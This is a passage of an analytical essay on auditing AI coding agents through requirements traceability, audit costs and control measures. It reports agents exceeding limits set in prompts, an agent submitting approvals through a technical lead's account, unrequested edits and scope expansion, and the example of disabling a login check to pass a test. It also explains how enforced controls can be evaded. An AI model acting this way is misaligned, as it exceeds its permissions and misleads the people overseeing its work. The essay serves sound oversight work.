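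A program can prove that a file changed, but not that the change serves a requirement, so a delimiter setting inside the export module would still pass the check. The comparison also can't reveal the missing message unless that message needed its own file.

### Limits enforced in code

A stricter approach prevents the change instead of detecting it. Abdo and Brom distinguish three ways to control an agent, which they take from Consort, a framework for coding agents. A team can use persuasion, giving the agent instructions that it may ignore. The team can also prepare a strong specification and plan and then trust the agent to build it, or use controls that the agent cannot edit. Nearly everything in Abdo and Brom's own workflow is persuasion. The exception is the reviewer's read-only access, which Claude Code enforces.

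There is little evidence that enforcement works better, and Abdo and Brom report it from other papers. In Dhruv and colleagues' study of scientific software, agents worked in loops. When only the prompt set the limit on repetitions, some loops exceeded it, including one that ran 67 times against a limit of 30. A loop whose limit the program enforced completed about as many files as a more complex arrangement of agents.

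That result concerns repetitions, not unrequested edits. Claim Plane, another system they cite, is closer to an audit. Each agent declares what it intends to change, and a program blocks any undeclared change that passes through it. An agent that can write to the files another way would escape this control. Few teams seem to use even simple limits. Madatha analysed 10,008 repositories and found that fewer than 1% of agents' configuration files declared permission boundaries, but treats this figure as indicative.

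In the CSV export, a program that blocked writes to the PDF code would have prevented the agent from renaming the variable. It would also have blocked the route (H5) if the task list had omitted the file with the routes, even though the button can't work without that route. The agent therefore needs a way to request access to another file, and the user must be the one to grant it. If the agent can extend its own list, as the coordinator did with the four figure tasks, the limit achieves little.

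A recorded approval can also be false. Abdo and Brom cite a twelve-week study by Manji at a financial technology startup that had begun requiring someone other than the author to review each change before it entered the main version of the code. Of the 263 merges that followed, 71 had no approval except one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. The software enforced the rule each time, and the record showed these approvals as a human's. Preventing this requires denying the agent access to any account that can approve its work.

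## What tracing costs and what it returns

If the agent can't be trusted to vouch for its own links, a person has to check at least some of them. That is one of four kinds of work in an audit, and each grows for a different reason:

| Work | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
| Writing the requirements | The length of the request and the number of later messages that change it |
| Judging links | The number of requirements multiplied by the number of change units |
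| Confirming links that a tool or an agent proposed | The number of proposals |
| Repairing links | How often the code or the requirements change, and how long the team keeps the links |

*Tracing Requirements and Source Code During Software Development* (Delater and Paech, 2013) reports that developers often don't create links between requirements and code because of the extra effort. An agent can write those links while it works, with almost no effort from the developer. But someone still has to confirm them, so much of the effort moves from the second row to the third.

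The work in the first row also takes less time now. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a developer can draft a specification in minutes, in conversation with the agent that will implement it. People still have to read the draft, and practitioners in the study reported spending more effort on planning and review. Those reports come from interviews and Reddit posts, because the study's repository data don't measure effort. The researchers also suggest that individual developers may benefit mainly from working out what they want before they delegate. If so, a list of requirements could be worth writing even if nobody traces it afterwards.

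Abdo and Brom's workflow gives some idea of how much people may have to read. In four projects, a reviewing agent checked 20 documents, mostly specifications, plans and task lists, and reported 508 findings. The main agent is supposed to fix the 75 blocking ones and pass the rest to the user, which would leave up to 433 for the user to read. Many were probably repeats, since the agent reviewed some documents six or seven times. The paper reports the reviewing agent's token use but not the hours people spent reading.

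### From 40 pairs to 18,000

The CSV export has five requirements and eight blocks, so the auditor has 40 pairs to judge. A task with 60 requirements and 300 blocks has 18,000 pairs. If each pair takes half a minute, the first audit takes 20 minutes and the second takes 150 hours.

The reviewer doesn't have to judge all 18,000 pairs, because in a backward trace they can move on after finding one requirement that justifies a block. Suppose 270 of the 300 blocks are justified and the reviewer finds the right requirement on the third try, on average. That takes 810 comparisons. The other 30 blocks are unrequested, and the reviewer has to compare each with all 60 requirements before flagging it, which takes another 1,800. A tenth of the blocks would then take up more than two-thirds of the work, so when an agent adds things nobody requested, its output also takes longer to audit.

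Grouping reduces the number of comparisons. Say the 60 requirements belong to 10 features, with six requirements each, and the reviewer sorts the 300 blocks into 40 groups by purpose. Matching groups to features takes 400 comparisons. If each group matches one feature, comparing every block with the six requirements of its group's feature takes another 1,800. The total is 2,200, or about 12% of the 18,000 comparisons needed without grouping.

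If tracing stopped after the first 400, the delimiter setting would pass as part of the export group. The second step will also miss links to requirements that apply everywhere, such as a date format for the whole site, because it never compares a block with another feature's requirements. Banerjee and colleagues found that 4 of 56 requirements in the Dronology drone project set a system-wide rule without naming a responsible component, and developers had implemented them across many classes.

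Egyed, Grünbacher and colleagues (2007) concluded from three case studies that trace links need broad coverage but can be imprecise. That seems right for later maintenance, because a link to roughly the right module is a useful place to start. Links used to audit for overreach need to be much more precise, because an imprecise link can hide a small unrequested change.

Screening is the other shortcut: the reviewer judges only the pairs that a program ranks as most similar. LiSSA's limit of 20 files per requirement has these effects on Banerjee and colleagues' three projects:

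| Project | All pairs | Pairs after screening | True links lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| eTour | 6,728 | 1,160 | 60 of 308 |
| iTrust | 29,606 | 2,620 | 134 of 286 |
| Dronology | 10,488 | 1,140 | 217 of 393 |

Screening removes more than 80% of the pairs in each project, but on Dronology it also removes more than half of the true links. Each lost link can cause a false alarm, which the reviewer then has to investigate.

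### Confirming what a tool proposes

A language model can judge the pairs instead, leaving a person to accept or reject the links it reports. The number of reported links varies widely with the method and the prompt. These are Banerjee and colleagues' counts for eTour:

| Method and prompt | Links to confirm | Share of all 6,728 pairs | True links among them (of 308) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, cautious | 314 | 5% | 169 |
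| Single reader, cautious | 336 | 5% | 188 |
| Debate, cautious | 457 | 7% | 217 |
| Debate, broad | 797 | 12% | 257 |
| Single reader, broad | 1,141 | 17% | 269 |

(The paper's text gives 314 for the cautious single reader, but its table shows that this is the count for retrieval.)

Each further gain in true links requires more confirmations per true link than the last. Moving from the cautious single reader to the cautious debate adds 121 links to confirm, of which 29 are true, or about four confirmations per true link. Moving from the broad debate to the broad single reader adds 344 links, of which only 12 are true, or about 29 confirmations per true link. At a minute per link, confirming the broad single reader's list would take 19 hours, compared with 13 hours for the broad debate's list.

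Banerjee and colleagues say the broad single reader's extra work appears justified when completeness matters most, because people may never find the links it misses. Whether the work is justified depends on how the team will use the links. Nineteen hours may be reasonable for a medical system that will be in service for ten years, but makes little sense for reviewing an afternoon's work by an agent.

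Counting confirmations assumes that each takes equal effort, which the researchers acknowledge is only an approximation. Some of the linked eTour files have about 15 lines, which a reviewer can check at a glance, but one iTrust file has 765 lines and several unrelated responsibilities.

Confirming links also can't recover those the tool never proposed. After a person checks all 1,141 links from the broad single reader, 39 true links remain among the 5,587 pairs it rejected. Someone searching those pairs at random would have to read about 140 for each missing link.

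### What the machine reviews cost

Abdo and Brom's records show how many tokens the automated part of checking can use. Their reviewing agent compares each document with a fixed list of defects, including some that a trace would find. It produced 111 reports and used at least 11.74 million tokens, or about 110,000 for each report with a recorded count. Reviews of plans and task lists used three-quarters of the total, while reviews of the records of completed work used only 5%.

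Only five of the 111 reports listed no defects, although that should be the usual result according to the reviewer's instructions. Nobody checked how many of the reported defects were real.

The surviving transcripts of three projects show where the tokens went:

| Review | Number | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First review after new input from the authors or a long pause | 31 | 24.7% |
| Repeat, after a report with a blocking finding | 21 | 25.5% |
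| Repeat, after a report without one | 30 | 49.8% |

The workflow specifies one review per document. Half of the tokens were spent reviewing documents again after a report without blocking findings, and 29 of those 30 repeats came from a single project. Six of the 30 produced a blocking finding. A strict limit of one review per document would have skipped those six, though some of the defects may have been new because the agent had revised the documents between reviews. Abdo and Brom suggest, but have not tested, showing the user how many tokens each repeat uses and letting the user decide.

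First reviews seem to be a better use of effort. Across the four projects with reports, the reviewer made a blocking finding on first review for 15 of the 20 documents.

Most of the blocking findings would not have come from a trace. The findings cite items on the defect lists 90 times. By a rough classification, 11 of those citations concern something that a later document did not cover, such as a criterion in the specification with no step in the plan. Another 14 concern an undeclared change or a decision made in a document or task to which nobody had delegated it. The other 65 are mostly about vague criteria, unproven claims and checks that nobody could run. Fixing these problems is useful, but a team that wants only the two traces could use a much shorter list.

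How a team arranges its agents also affects the cost. Abdo and Brom report that in Dhruv and colleagues' study, a loop with limits enforced in code cost about a third as much per file as a more complex arrangement of agents.

### Keeping the links current

A team that keeps its links has to update them as the code and requirements change. In the large task, one new block needs up to 60 comparisons and one new requirement up to 300. The reviewer of a single delegated task can avoid this work by discarding the matrix once the user has accepted the result, but the next person to ask why the code exists will have to trace it again.

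Rempel (2016), in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*, writes that links decay as software changes and that projects often create them as an afterthought. Links can be poor even in regulated industries. Rempel cites an analysis of records that medical device makers sent to the US Food and Drug Administration. All the makers had tried to follow the agency's guidance on traceability, but almost all of the submissions had serious deficiencies, including missing links, redundant links and links at the wrong level of detail.

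Links between specifications and agents' code may also decay. Developers in Agarwal and colleagues' study said they compared the two mainly when they finished a change, and less often later.

### What developers gain from links

The best-known test of the benefits is a controlled experiment reported in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (Mäder and Egyed, 2015). The 71 participants worked on real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects, with trace links for half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper, so the experiment tested whether they could work out what to change, not how well they wrote code. With links, they were on average 24% faster and produced 50% more correct solutions.

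These effects are large, but the time saved doesn't account for the work of making the links. If a task takes an hour without links and "24% faster" means 24% less time, links save about 14 minutes per task. At a minute each, confirming the broad debate's 797 links on eTour would take as long as the links save over about 55 tasks. Counting the extra correct solutions would lower that number, while wrong or missing links would raise it. A busy project might reach 55 tasks in a few months, but an agent's one-off script will never involve that many.

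The experiment's participants used links to find the code they had to change. An auditor uses them to find work that is missing or unrequested, so the participants' better navigation doesn't show that links help anyone notice a delimiter setting.

A field study by Rempel and Mäder, summarised in Mäder (2015), *The benefits of traceability during software implementation*, looks at software quality more directly. They measured how well the existing links supported a particular development activity for each component of medium-sized and large open-source projects, and compared this with the number of defects in the component. Mäder reports that traceability significantly affected the defect rate and concludes that it improves quality, but the summary doesn't give the size of the effect. The comparison is observational, so something other than the links may explain part of the effect. For example,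 developers who record links carefully may also test carefully.

Both studies predate coding agents. In the newer experiments, agents rather than people use the links. Chen and colleagues' TraceDev left out more functions when the agent that maintains its links was removed, and Liu and colleagues' RepoTrace helped most models keep earlier requirements working. None of these studies compares a person who audits an agent's change in both directions with a person who only reads the diff. The main benefit of an audit is catching failures that an ordinary review would miss, and that benefit therefore remains unmeasured.

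### Tracing according to value

Heindl and Biffl's value-based tracing reduces the effort of tracing without abandoning it. The project manager decides how precisely to trace each requirement based on its value to the people who want the software, its risk and likelihood of change, and the effort needed to trace it. In their case study, this took around 35% of the effort of tracing everything. The saving is worthwhile only if the team chooses the right requirements to trace precisely, which effort figures don't measure.

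When a team records links, it usually doesn't know what it will need them for. In *Value-Based Requirements Traceability*, Heindl, Biffl, Egyed and Grünbacher therefore recommend recording rough links quickly, refining the valuable ones, and refining others later if their value changes.

For delegated work, the same reasoning can be put as a rule. An audit is worth doing if

p × d × H > C

where p is the chance that the work contains a failure that ordinary review would miss, d is the chance that the audit finds it, H is the harm avoided by finding it, and C is the cost of the audit. Suppose the audit of the CSV export takes 20 minutes, p is 10% and d is 70%. (The percentages are invented.) The audit pays if the failure would cost more than 20 / 0.07 = 286 minutes, or nearly five hours. A silently shortened report could easily cost that much if someone sends it to an accountant.

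Nobody knows p or d for a particular task, but the rule helps to sort tasks:

| Delegated task | Reason | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Login, payments, access rights or a database migration | An error can do harm before anybody notices, and may be impossible to undo | Both directions, with the command log |
| A feature with several requirements, such as the CSV export | One missing requirement is easy to overlook when the rest works | Both directions |
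| A bug fix with a reliable test for the bug | The test shows whether the bug is gone, but not what else the agent changed | Backward only |
| A library update across many files | The build and tests reveal most missing updates, but an unrelated edit can hide in a long diff | Backward only, by group |
| A throwaway script in an isolated folder | Deleting the folder undoes the work | Neither |
| A typo in the documentation | The reviewer can read the whole diff in seconds | Neither |

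A backward check is enough only when something else, such as a test, verifies that each requirement was met. If a bug-fix request contains four conditions and the test covers one, the reviewer has to trace the other three forward. A test is also a poor substitute for the forward trace if a wrong fix can satisfy it, as when an agent disables a login check to make a failing test pass.

The reviewer can also vary the effort within a task. In the CSV export, the row limit and its message are worth testing with a long report, because an error there loses data, but a quick look at the reformatting is enough.

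### Small changes that are easy to undo

Suppose a user asks for a new label on a button. Writing down the requirement, tracing the change and recording the result could easily take longer than reverting a mistake. If a mistake would waste 15 minutes, and the chances are the same as before, an audit saves about one minute on average. A matrix with one row and one column also gives the reviewer no information that isn't in the diff. Most developers in Agarwal and colleagues' study skip specifications for small tasks, which suggests they have reached a similar conclusion.

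A small request can lead to a large change. In Tang and colleagues' sessions, a developer asked for a minimal change to one database column and got a full migration workflow. People can only undo changes they notice, and an unnoticed edit becomes harder to remove once later work depends on it. Even when someone notices a deleted file, version control can't restore it if the file was never tracked.

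These replies justify looking at what the agent did, which takes much less work than a full trace. The user can wait to see the list of changed files and the command log before deciding how much to audit. If the agent changed one label and ran the tests, there is nothing left to trace. If it changed nine files or pushed a commit, the user should trace those changes and actions backward, even if the request was small.
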